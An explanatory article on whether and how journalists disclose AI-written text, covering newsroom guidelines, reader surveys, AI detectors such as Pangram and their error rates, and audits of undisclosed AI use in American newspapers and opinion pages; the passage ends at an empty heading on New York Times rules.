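# Disclosure of AI-written text in journalism and opinion writing

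## What counts as AI-written text, and what does it mean to disclose it?

Disclosure of AI-written text means telling readers that a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that composes text in response to instructions) wrote or helped write what they are reading. News publishers, academic journals and online platforms have different rules about which uses require disclosure, to whom and in what form.

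AI-generated text is text whose wording came mainly from a language model, whoever supplied the ideas. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote while using a model for part of the work, such as editing, shortening or summarising. Many disputes over disclosure concern articles that fall between the two.

### Background

Software was producing news stories well before ChatGPT. In 2014 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, announced that it would automate most of its stories about US companies' earnings. Its reporters had been writing about 300 of these each quarter. Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* explained that software from Automated Insights, using data from Zacks Investment Research, could produce up to 4,400. AP staff planned to check every story at first and do only spot checks later. A year later, White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*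 reported that output had passed 3,000 stories a quarter. How We Get To Next's *Talking With Bots* reported that most of AP's automated stories reached the wire without an editor's review.

AP and Automated Insights designed the structure of the earnings stories in advance, and the software filled in the numbers. Bad data could put a wrong figure into a story, but the software could not make up a quotation. Unlike these programs, a language model writes its own sentences and can produce a hallucinated claim, meaning a false statement, quotation or source presented as fact.

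Outlets were already split over whether to tell readers. AP's automated stories each carried a note that began "This story was generated automatically by Automated Insights" and named the data source, according to Poynter (2015), the website of an American journalism institute. The Los Angeles Times used a program called Quakebot to turn US Geological Survey alerts into short earthquake reports, each of which ended with a line about the algorithm. Sutton, a Canadian journalism student, wrote in 2014 that most outlets running such stories told their readers nothing. Tal Montal and Zvi Reich later examined 174 automated stories from 12 websites and interviewed seven journalists for *I, Robot. You, Journalist. Who is the Author?*, Poynter (2016) reported. Some of the stories carried a human author's name, some credited the newsroom in general and some had no byline.

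OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first well-known dispute over disclosure followed within weeks. The technology site CNET had published financial explainers written with AI under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers could learn that AI was used only by clicking the byline, and CNET discussed the experiment with them only after other publications exposed it, according to Fortune (2023). CNET's editor then changed the byline and moved the disclosure to where readers could see it, Talking Biz News reported in January 2023.

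Newsrooms began writing AI guidelines in large numbers in 2023. In *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) compared the guidelines of 52 news organisations and professional bodies in twelve countries. Of the 33 guidelines with a known publication date, 29 appeared in 2023, and the oldest, from Finland's press council, dated from January 2020. Disclosure was one of the points they agreed on most, with 47 of the 52 organisations (90%) requiring it in some form. But 39 of those 47 did not specify how to tell readers. Of the other eight, three chose a note at the end of the article, two the byline, two an entry in a register and one a text box.

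Toff and Simon later summarised this result in a way that is easy to misread, writing in *Or they could just not use it?* that 90% required disclosure and 82% did not specify how or under what circumstances. The 82% is a share of the 47 organisations that required disclosure, or three-quarters of the full sample, and it counts only those that did not say how to disclose. Becker and colleagues did not count how many said when to disclose, but they gave examples. One outlet wanted a notice on any item produced "wholly or partly" by automated means, while another recommended a label where AI had served "as more than a mere aid" and left staff to decide what that meant. Forty-eight of the 52 documents had no enforcement mechanism. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since the researchers approached 207 organisations, of which 127 never replied and ten had a policy but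 would not share it.

### The range of AI use in writing

The phrase "more than a mere aid" is hard to apply because writers can use a model at many stages of their work. Suppose a local reporter is responsible for a 700-word article about a council's vote to close a library.

| Use of AI | What happens | Whose wording the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | The model fixes typing errors in a finished draft | The reporter's |
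| Shortening | The model cuts a 1,000-word draft to 700 words | Mostly the reporter's |
| Rewriting | The model recasts the draft sentence by sentence | Largely the model's, in the reporter's order |
| Drafting from notes | The model turns the reporter's interviews and notes into an article | The model's, built on the reporter's facts |
| Drafting from a one-line request | The reporter types "700 words on the library vote" | The model's, along with most of the facts |
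| Publication without human review | Nobody reads the article before it goes out | Any of the above |

The first two rows describe AI-assisted text and the fourth and fifth AI-generated text. Rewriting falls on the border. Drafting from notes belongs with the one-line request because the model writes the sentences, even though the reporter has attended the meeting and asked the questions. Cleveland's Plain Dealer uses this method. Its reporters collect quotations and information, software writes the story, and a person edits it, as the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University described in 2026.

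The amount of AI wording in an article is separate from how much human review it received. When AI drafts a story about a council meeting from a one-line request, an editor can still check every fact against the minutes, while a newsroom can run automatic spelling correction that nobody reviews. The label "AI-generated" alone doesn't tell readers whether anyone checked the article, which may matter more to its accuracy than how much of the wording came from AI.

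Researchers at Oxford surveyed over 1,000 UK journalists between August and November 2024 and found that light uses of AI were more common than drafting. The University of Oxford reported that 30% used AI at least monthly for copy-editing and 10% for first drafts. The Reuters Institute, the university's journalism research centre, reported that 16% used it at least monthly for parts of articles such as headlines. These figures are two years old and probably understate present use.

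### Where people draw the line

Most people put the boundary somewhere between correcting a text and composing it, though few agree on exactly where. Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter about the news business, argues in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing* (2026) that AI composition and substantive editing need disclosure but AI copy editing does not. He also exempts cuts made to fit the space, unless they alter the substance. He concedes that the two kinds of editing form a continuum, and the library article shows why. A model that removes 300 words may remove the one councillor who objected, and the reporter may regard that as a cut for space.

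Ordinary readers make a similar distinction. For *Transparency is More Than a Label* (2026), Cools, Morosoli and colleagues ran three focus groups with 21 Dutch people in the summer of 2024. One participant thought that polishing a text or verifying its sources might need no disclosure, but that asking for an article about Ukraine's president and posting the result straight away was "something else". Another wanted three labels, for full, partial and low AI involvement. A 2024 Reuters Institute survey in six countries asked which uses of AI should be disclosed when news is produced mostly by AI with some human oversight. Of those who answered, 32% chose spelling and grammar editing, 35% chose headline writing, and around half chose writing the article's text. Only 5% thought none of the listed uses needed disclosure. Even for writing the article's text, a large minority did not choose disclosure,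 which fits poorly with the claim that practically all readers want it. The nonprofit Trusting News did find that 94% of its respondents wanted journalists to disclose their AI use, but its question was much more general.

What is it about a use of AI that makes people think readers should hear of it? Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people in the United States a short description of a writing situation and asked whether disclosure was necessary, yes or no. Some took the reader's position and some the writer's. The descriptions varied in four respects:

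- whether the writer could have produced comparable work without AI
- how much effort the writer put in
- how closely the writer steered the model
- how much of the model's output went into the final text unchanged

The writer's effort made no detectable difference, so to these people, spending an evening refining prompts for the library article would not excuse the reporter from disclosure. The other three factors did matter. Heavy use of unchanged AI output multiplied the odds that a reader would call disclosure necessary by about 2.6, and close steering by the writer cut those odds by roughly 70%.

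Writers saw less need for disclosure than readers did, with odds about 80% lower in the study's baseline case, where the writer gave the AI little direction. The study's statistical model implies that this gap almost disappears when the writer directs the AI closely. If so, writers and readers disagree most about text the AI wrote with little direction, which is the case readers care most about. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers tend to credit themselves for a good result. The study used scenarios such as cover letters, tutorials and blog posts, so its findings may not apply to news.

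Accurate disclosure depends on the writer knowing what the model contributed. At a panel of journal editors described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one speaker, Glickman, said that after many rounds of exchange even an honest author may struggle to reconstruct where their own reasoning ended. The panel could not agree on a single reporting rule for all uses. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes a more detailed record, with six graded codes that cover, among other things, how far AI restructured the text, how it generated the wording, how much it contributed to the ideas and how thoroughly a person reviewed the result. An author can attach the codes to a whole document or a single paragraph, and software can expand them into a written statement. But the grades still depend on the author's memory, so they don't resolve the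 difficulty Glickman described.

### Forms of disclosure

The most direct form of disclosure is a label on the article itself. The Philippine news site Rappler labels its automatic article summaries, warning that they "may have errors" and advising readers to consult the full article. Participants in the Dutch focus groups wanted labels at the very top, for instance where the dateline goes, because they feared publishers would bury them in footnotes. Labels are short, so readers can learn from them only that AI was involved somewhere.

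A byline can also disclose AI use. The German tabloid Express credits its mostly AI-generated articles to "Klara Indernach", whose initials are the German abbreviation for AI, according to Simon's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*. Readers who don't recognize the initials see only a woman's name, so the disclosure depends on the accompanying note, which names a responsible editor. Tofel would prefer "By Susie Smith and Claude". Newsrooms seem to be moving away from AI bylines, however. Fast Company Middle East's *The robot byline is quietly disappearing* reports that Fortune and Business Insider dropped their experiments with them, and argues that a byline has always meant "I stand by all these words" more than "I wrote all these words". Kelly McBride, Poynter's media ethicist, made a related point in 2016 about crediting programmers, saying that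 a byline exists so that readers with questions know whom to ask.

Disclosure notes at the end of a text have room for detail, but readers reach them last, if at all. When Trusting News used ChatGPT to summarise published articles in a 2023 post, it named the tool in its note, gave its reason for using it, described the task and said that a human had edited the text (Poynter, 2023).

Some publishers rely on a policy covering the whole outlet instead of labeling each story. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) lists this among the designs that news readers suggested, since it would spare them the same notice on every story. A policy page explains how a newspaper uses AI in general, but not whether a model drafted a particular article.

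The last form of disclosure is a correction after publication. Examples are CNET's moved disclosure and the note the Financial Times added to a piece by a Harvard professor who had broken its rules by using AI to condense his own work. By the time a correction appears, many people have read the article without the information. Unlike an ordinary label, a correction also serves as a public reprimand.

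### Telling the editor and telling the reader

An attestation is a contributor's statement to an editor about AI use. The publication decides what to do with it, so readers may never learn of the AI use, even if the writer fully disclosed it to the editor. The medical journal JAMA asks authors to identify the tool, its version and developer, the date, the purpose and the affected content, according to an editor on the journal panel. That is far more detail than any newspaper label contains. Many newsroom rules also began as internal documents. Of the 52 guidelines that Becker and colleagues collected, 18 were for staff only.

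Tofel insists that "the person who deserves the disclosure is the reader." But publishers need the attestation first, because they can't disclose AI use they don't know about. The journal editors acknowledged that they relied heavily on authors' honesty, and they identified no reliable way to detect a false statement or enforce the rule.

### Reasons for and against

The oldest argument for disclosure is that readers have a right to know. In the interview *When data writes…who is the author?*, Montal said that most of the people Montal and Reich interviewed accepted this argument for automated stories, although most also saw no need for a special crediting policy. A second argument is about honesty. Someone who signs an article implies that they wrote it, which is partly false if they hide a model's contribution. Disclosure can also warn readers of possible errors, as Rappler's label does.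 That warning has some value on a summary that links to the full article, but less when readers have nothing to check the text against.

Another argument for disclosure is that an outlet required to announce its use of AI has a reason to look harder at what it prints. In *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, Navaroli (2026) writes that "radical transparency keeps journalists honest" and saves them from embarrassing admissions later. Navaroli, who teaches at Columbia's journalism school, even discloses that autocomplete reminded her how to spell "chagrin". Her argument is plausible, but she offers no evidence that outlets labelling their use of AI make fewer mistakes.

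But disclosure carries a stigma. Writers expect readers to think less of their work if they admit to using AI, and experiments on trust give that expectation some support. The worry predates language models. In 2014 the founder of Automated Insights suggested that outlets might keep quiet because readers would look for faults in a story they knew a robot had written. David Swick, who taught journalism ethics in Halifax, replied that the secret would come out anyway. The stigma is a weak argument for silence, since it implies that readers would use the information. It does explain why rules that depend on voluntary honesty are fragile, because any harm from disclosure falls on the writer at once, while the benefit goes mostly to other people.

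Vagueness is the more practical objection. Simon asks whether a newsroom should disclose AI transcription of an interview or only the text that readers see, and points out that a label can wrongly imply that human work is accurate and AI work suspect. Participants in discussions summarised in CNTI's *If, When and How to Communicate Journalistic Uses of AI* feared that labels without a clear purpose would lead people to ignore the ones that matter. Swedish publishers reached a similar view in their 2024 joint recommendations, which The Fix's *Swedish publishers offer joint recommendations for AI transparency in media* (2024) summed up as advice to be transparent, "but not too transparent". These are good reasons to exempt the spelling check on the library article, but much weaker reasons to object to a specific note on an article that a model drafted.

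Finally, critics ask why disclosure rules should single out AI. Editors rewrite paragraphs, wire agencies supply whole passages, and ghostwriters write articles that other people sign, usually without the reader being told. Tofel accepts the comparison, but he thinks publications should disclose both kinds of help, because it makes no sense to him to require disclosure of a machine's help and not a person's.

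## How much AI-written text do newspapers publish, and how is it detected?

Few newspapers label the articles that AI helps to write, so counting labels can't show how common such articles are. Researchers instead use AI detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether a text is AI-generated. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and it flagged about 9% of them. The reliability of that figure depends on how the detector works and how often it is wrong.

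### How a detector works

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text's words were to a language model, and treated predictable text as a sign of AI because models tend to choose likely words. But people writing in a second language also tend to keep to common words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of those essays, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

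Pangram, by contrast, is a neural network that learns from examples of human and AI writing. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company trains it. The company takes a human-written text, such as an old newspaper report on a council's vote to close a library, and has a language model write another that is similar in subject and form, so the network has to learn differences in the writing itself. The company then runs the network on large collections of human writing, adds the texts that it wrongly flags to the training examples, and trains the network again. According to Pangram, after several rounds the network very rarely flags human writing as AI-written.

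Pangram judges a long article by cutting it into segments, scoring each one and combining the scores into a verdict. Russell and colleagues used version 2 and grouped its labels, such as "Unlikely AI" and "Likely AI", into three verdicts: human-written, AI-generated and mixed. A mixed verdict means that some segments look human-written and others AI-generated, but it doesn't show how the writer used AI.

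Later versions of Pangram also grade the degree of AI involvement. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a score of up to 0.25 means human, 0.75 or more means AI, and anything in between means light or moderate AI assistance. The percentages that journalists quote, as in "70% AI", usually refer to how much of the article's text Pangram attributes to AI, not to this score.

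These detectors give a verdict and a score, but no evidence that an editor could check. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that plagiarism checkers, by contrast, show the passage that a writer copied, so anyone can compare it with the original.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can miss a text that AI wrote or wrongly flag one that a person wrote. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Pangram's makers accept more misses to avoid false accusations, and for one earlier version they reported making false positives five times less likely than misses. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% for the newer Pangram 4, or about one human-written text in 24,000.

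Those are the company's own figures, but outside tests have also found low rates:

- Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three leading commercial detectors and measured a false positive rate of 0.08% for Pangram.
- The research group Epoch AI tested 495 passages that 99 well-known writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero, a rival detector, flagged none of them, while a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19.
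- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a check of 20,100 older web pages, of which Pangram 4 flagged two.

A detector that wrongly flags one text in 500 would still have more than a one-in-three chance of making no errors on 495 passages, so a perfect score on that test doesn't establish an error rate of zero. The rate also depends heavily on whether mixed verdicts count. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined essays by applicants to an American master's programme. Among essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part, Pangram labelled at most 0.1% AI-generated, but between 1.4% and 2.8% either AI-generated or mixed. Each applicant submitted five essays, so between 6% and 12% of applicants in those years had at least one essay with either label. A mixed verdict is therefore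 much weaker evidence of AI use than an AI-generated one, but counts of AI use in newspapers usually add the two together.

Tests on old texts have another weakness. Researchers use these texts because they can be sure people wrote them, but the detector's maker may have trained it on the same texts as human examples. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with a test on the Pan African Review, where a contributor had argued that detectors are biased against African writers, who learn to write careful, formal English. A blogger called Cremieux then ran 150 of the magazine's articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The share of flagged articles began to rise in 2024 and rose sharply over the next two years. If formal African English triggered the detector, it should have flagged the older articles too, unless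 Pangram had been trained on them as human examples.

Early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language, but that bias seems to have largely gone from the leading ones. Masrour and colleagues report no false flags on 91 TOEFL essays that early detectors had wrongly flagged, although they warn that a company can easily train a detector on a public test. Isley and colleagues provide better evidence, because the admissions essays they used were private. They found no sign that their main detector, GPTZero, wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken English tests more often than others. The evidence of false flags for autistic writers is only anecdotal.

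Detectors miss AI text more often than they wrongly flag human text, especially when someone is trying to avoid detection. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that models wrote from a simple request. When the models were given five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones. It also catches only about 71% of AI text in languages other than English, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Detectors can also temporarily miss text from new models. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

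### Text that AI only edited

The hardest texts to judge are those that a person wrote and AI then edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test on research paper abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After a model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. For lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero flagged 49%.

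Those flags are correct if people take them to mean that a model changed the text, but wrong if people take them to mean that a model composed it. A flag on the library article from the previous section might mean that the reporter had a model write the whole thing, or only that she had one tidy up her draft. Most people, and many newsrooms, treat those two cases very differently. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) is about academic reviewing, but any newspaper that allowed AI editing and banned AI drafting would have the same trouble enforcing its rule. Pangram says that Pangram 4 can tell light polishing from full generation, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. If that holds up in outside tests, such a rule would become easier to enforce.

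Verdicts can also change with the amount of text submitted. A reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a year-old post. In deBoer (2026), *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, he reports that Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI, then rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human, both with high confidence. When he cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram called those human as well. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that a detector can be highly accurate across a large collection and still give verdicts on a passage that depend on its context. A screenshot of one paragraph's result is therefore poor evidence, and it is better to check the whole article.

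### The audit of American newspapers

Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a total of 17,059 articles (9.1%).

The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* has several co-authors who worked for Pangram, including its co-founder Bradley Emi. The lead author, Jenna Russell, later co-wrote the company's report on Pangram 4. The company benefits from findings that AI text is common and that its product can detect it. The outside tests of Pangram make it unlikely that this interest produced the main result. The researchers also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human-written, but to only 392 of the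 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. The comparison left out articles that Pangram had labelled mixed, where disagreement would probably be greater.

The 9.1% average hides large differences between groups of articles:

| Group of articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
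| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime and law | 5.2% |
| War and conflict | 4.3% |
| English-language articles | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |

Half of the smaller papers had rates below 3%, and a minority with very high rates pulled up the average, so the average doesn't show that local papers in general rely on AI. The researchers could find circulation figures for only about half of the papers, and most of those figures were from around 2019. Only 24 papers were in the large group.

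Ownership explains some of the concentration. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own chains of local papers, had rates above 15%, while Hearst and Nash Holdings, the owner of The Washington Post, were below 1%. Boone's papers used AI across many subjects, and Pangram flagged 68% of their science and technology articles and 56% of their lifestyle and leisure articles. Advance Publications, which owns cleveland.com and other regional sites, used AI much more for weather than for other subjects, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather articles.

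The weather figures may include false positives. Masrour and colleagues warn that Pangram is more likely to wrongly flag templated or automated writing, and weather reports are often written that way. Advance also tells readers that it uses AI for weather reports, so some of this AI text is disclosed.

Most of the flagged articles in other languages were in Spanish, possibly because newspapers translate English articles by machine. To test this explanation, Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 articles into 12 languages and ran the translations through Pangram. Of 100 articles that Pangram had classified as human-written in English, it flagged only four after translation into Spanish. Translation made Pangram miss AI text much more often than it made Pangram flag human text. Machine translation alone is therefore unlikely to explain a rate of 31%, although the test covered only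 one translation model.

Some AI text probably enters newspapers without the reporter knowing. The researchers tested long quotations separately and found at least one AI-flagged quotation in 3.4% of the human-written articles that contained a long quotation. In one Calexico Chronicle article, an official's remarks about a grant for greener school campuses appeared to be AI-generated and had probably reached the paper that way. A label on the reporter's own work would not cover such quotations, and an attestation from the reporter would be honest but incomplete.

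Newspapers also share many articles. Among articles that appeared in more than one paper, Pangram flagged 3.1% of exact copies but 14.3% of versions with somewhat different wording. Some papers may use AI to reword shared stories, which would explain the difference, but the researchers didn't test this.

### How often newspapers disclosed AI use

Russell and colleagues searched 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure of AI use. Only seven (3.5%) had one. They also searched the newspapers' websites for AI policies. Twelve had a public policy that allowed some AI use, two had a public ban, and they found no policy for the other 186. An earlier version of the audit covered 100 articles and found five disclosures. The abstract of their paper, as published in July 2026, still gives the older count.

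These results are hard to compare with the 90% of organisations that required disclosure in the study by Becker and colleagues, because that study covered only organisations with guidelines, while most of the papers in this audit apparently had no public rule to follow. The 3.5% figure also includes mixed articles, in which AI may have only edited the text, and many rules wouldn't require a label for that. The figure shows that readers are rarely told about AI use, but it doesn't measure how many reporters broke a rule.

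The researchers also chose ten reporters who had at least three flagged articles in the summer sample and had been publishing before November 2022, and collected 20,132 of their articles from 14 papers. Nine of the ten had at least a decade of experience. Pangram flagged almost none of their work from before ChatGPT, but it flagged 15.7% of their articles in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. Individual rates for 2025 ranged from 2.3% to 90.1% (519 of 576 articles). None of the ten disclosed any AI use to readers, and none of those the researchers contacted replied.

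The researchers picked these reporters because they had flagged articles, so the rates don't describe reporters in general. The comparison over time is still useful because, if a reporter's natural style caused false flags, Pangram should have flagged the older articles too.

### AI text on opinion pages

Russell and colleagues collected 44,803 opinion pieces that The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post published between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 0.96% of them, or about 430. The rate rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

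In the summer of 2025, 4.56% of opinion pieces were flagged for AI use, compared with 0.71% of news articles in the same three papers. The gap was widest at The Washington Post (5.51% against 0.55%) and narrowest at The New York Times (2.94% against 1.80%). Nearly nine in ten of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI-written text, so the share flagged as entirely AI-written was far below 4.56%.

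Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors. Pangram flagged politicians, executives and scientists at the highest rates, and flagged fewer than 0.5% of pieces by veteran columnists. Guest writers don't have a newsroom's support or training, and many have never written for a newspaper. The researchers recommended that newspapers ask them for a formal statement about AI use when they submit a piece.

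*AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a more recent count, for guest essays only. After the investor Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI for a Journal op-ed, the news site Semafor ran a month's guest essays from the same three papers through Pangram. Of the 310 essays, Pangram attributed at least 80% of the text to AI in ten and a smaller part in another 40, and classified the rest as human-written. The Times published 12 of the flagged essays, the Post 17 and the Journal 21.

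The 50 essays make up 16% of the total, over three times the share that Russell and colleagues found a year earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one included staff columnists, who rarely use AI, and came from an older version of the detector. AI use by guest writers has probably grown, but the counts can't show by how much.

Semafor named an essay on cyberattacks that the Times published on August 2, by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency. Pangram flagged it, and Easterly did not respond to Semafor, so readers have only the detector's result. Semafor also named an essay about cheating with AI at universities, which the Post published on August 9 and Pangram rated 100% AI. Its author, Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, said that he had written it from his own thinking and then used ChatGPT to refine a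 few arguments and check the grammar. He added that the Post had edited it several times and that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like himself.

In a follow-up article, *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026), the student newspaper The Dartmouth reported that more of Schnell's op-eds and some of his academic articles had been flagged. Schnell said that he used AI to make writing more efficient but not as a substitute for his own judgment or authorship.

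Bias against non-native speakers is a weak explanation, since the best-known evidence for it comes from early detectors and Schnell says he used ChatGPT on the essay. The disagreement is about how much of the wording came from the model. His account could be true even with a 100% rating, because Pangram often flags text that AI has only lightly edited. Pangram similarly flagged a Berkeley mathematics professor's op-ed on falling standards as partly AI-assisted. She said she had used AI only for editing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*. Her explanation is compatible with Pangram's verdict.

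### How many flags are false?

Even a very accurate detector can produce a large share of false flags if few of the texts contain AI writing. The best estimate of Pangram's error rate on opinion pieces comes from those published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five of 5,029, or about 0.1%. Multiplying that rate by the number of articles in each group gives a rough count of false flags:

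| Articles | Number | Flagged | Expected false flags | False share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pieces before December 2022 | 5,029 | 5 | 5 | Practically all |
| All opinion pieces, 2022 to 2025 | 44,803 | About 430 | About 45 | About 10% |
| Opinion pieces, summer 2025 | 3,420 | About 156 | About 3 | About 2% |
| News articles, summer 2025 | 186,507 | 17,059 | About 187 | About 1% |

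The detector is equally accurate in every row, but the amount of AI text differs. So a flag on an opinion piece from early 2022 is almost certainly a mistake, while a flag on one from the summer of 2025 is probably right.

Because the estimate is based on only five errors, the true error rate could plausibly lie between 0.04% and 0.23%, according to Russell and colleagues. At the upper end, about 100 of the 430 flagged opinion pieces, or nearly a quarter, would be false flags.

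The estimate for news is also less certain because its error rate comes from opinion pieces in three national papers. Local news contains more templated text, which might cause more errors. If Pangram made mistakes on local news as often as it did on the admissions essays, where it labeled between 1.4% and 2.8% of human-written texts as AI-generated or mixed, between 14% and 29% of the flagged news articles would be false flags. The share of all articles with real AI text would then fall from 9.1% to between 6.5% and 8%. Any AI text that Pangram missed would raise that figure. So even on a pessimistic view of the detector, a lot of news articles contain AI text, although the exact percentage may be different.

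### What a flag proves about one writer

On November 25, 2026, The New York Times published a guest essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers soon posted results from the AI detector Pangram that attributed over 70% of the text to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, reported that the news site Futurism got the same result. Futurism also tested several of Alpert's other pieces from 2026, in outlets including The Wall Street Journal and Fox News. Pangram attributed more than 90% of their text to AI, and all of it in a few cases. It rated an essay he wrote for the Times in 2012 as entirely human.

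Alpert denied using AI for any of the pieces. He said he had sometimes accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions, that his style had changed over the years, and that Times editors had revised the essay several times. He also suspected that some of the criticism was political. The Times, which bans its contributors from using generative AI even for editing, did not respond to Futurism.

Suppose that 5% of opinion pieces contain AI text, and that Pangram flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of 10,000 pieces, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about ten, so a flagged piece would have about a 98% chance of containing AI text. That is strong evidence against Alpert, but it describes flagged pieces as a group, and the writers of the ten wrongly flagged pieces would say the same thing he does.

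The flags on Alpert's other articles are not independent tests, because if his present style happened to resemble a model's, Pangram would keep making the same mistake. They do make it less likely that editing at the Times explains the results, since editors at other publications would need to have had the same effect on his prose.

Like the ten reporters' older work, the 2012 essay is a useful comparison, since it suggests that Alpert's style didn't always set off the detector. But that style could have changed in 14 years, and Pangram might have been trained on the essay. Articles from 2021 and 2022 would make a better comparison, because a sudden jump in flags after ChatGPT's release would be hard to explain by a gradual change in style.

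Some readers thought they didn't need a detector. The journalist Kelsey Piper found it strange that anyone could read the essay without noticing that it was AI. Most people are less reliable at this than they might expect. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether essays were human or AI-written, and scored their answers against GPTZero's verdicts. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who use language models every day may do better, but a reader's impression is not strong independent confirmation of a detector's flag.

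The results are evidence against Alpert's account, but they are not conclusive. They also can't show who added any AI wording, or whether a model drafted the essay or rewrote something he had already written.

Drafts could help answer those questions. Many word processors keep a version history, a record of how a document changed over time. If an essay grew over several days, with abandoned sentences and paragraphs that moved around, that would support a writer who denies using AI. If whole polished paragraphs appeared at once, that would suggest pasting, although people also paste from their own notes. A version history isn't conclusive, because someone could retype a model's text by hand, but inventing a convincing series of false starts would take much more effort.

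The Times presumably still has the draft that Alpert first submitted and the changes its editors made. Running that draft through a detector would show whether the flagged passages were there from the start, and comparing it with the published essay would test his suggestion that editing shaped the prose. Neither step would require Alpert to provide evidence from his own files.

Alpert asked whether writers must now spend extra time documenting their work in case they have to defend it. Many may have to, especially if they depend on clients who use detectors. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, lost a possible job when a client told her several detectors had flagged her writing sample, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). She told the client she had written it all herself, but the job was minor and she didn't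 pursue the matter. She has since changed the way she writes.

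## What do newsrooms' rules require?

The New York Times rule that Jonathan Alpert denies breaking is among the strictest in American journalism. It bars contributors from almost every use of AI on their text, so a contributor who follows it has nothing to disclose. Some newsrooms let AI write certain kinds of articles, which they label. Others let staff use AI for a range of tasks if a journalist checks the result. Several newsrooms have loosened or rewritten their rules since 2023.

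No outside body sets a binding standard for American newspapers. In 2026, the Society of Professional Journalists, whose code of ethics hangs in many newsrooms, drafted the code's first revision in 12 years. Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, reported that the rise of AI was the first reason for the update and that the code remains voluntary. A reporter's obligations therefore depend on the employer.

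### Newsrooms that forbid AI-generated text

Most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban generative AI for writing, according to *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews that the Columbia Journalism Review published in July. Eileen O'Reilly, head of standards at the news site Axios, said that staff do not create any text with generative AI. A model can still influence the wording at Axios. It may suggest a stronger headline, which the reporter should then edit, and a tool called Axiomizer offers reporters grammar fixes and sharper sentences. O'Reilly promised that Axios would be open with readers if it ever began to publish generated text.

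Bloomberg News journalists must not use AI to write or edit a story from scratch, and must clearly label work in which they use it "in a significant way", its head of editorial standards, Laura Zelenko, told CJR. Humans oversee everything the newsroom publishes, and each journalist is responsible for every word they publish. Zelenko described plagiarism as a firing offence but named no penalty for omitting a label.

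### The New York Times' rules for freelancers and for staff

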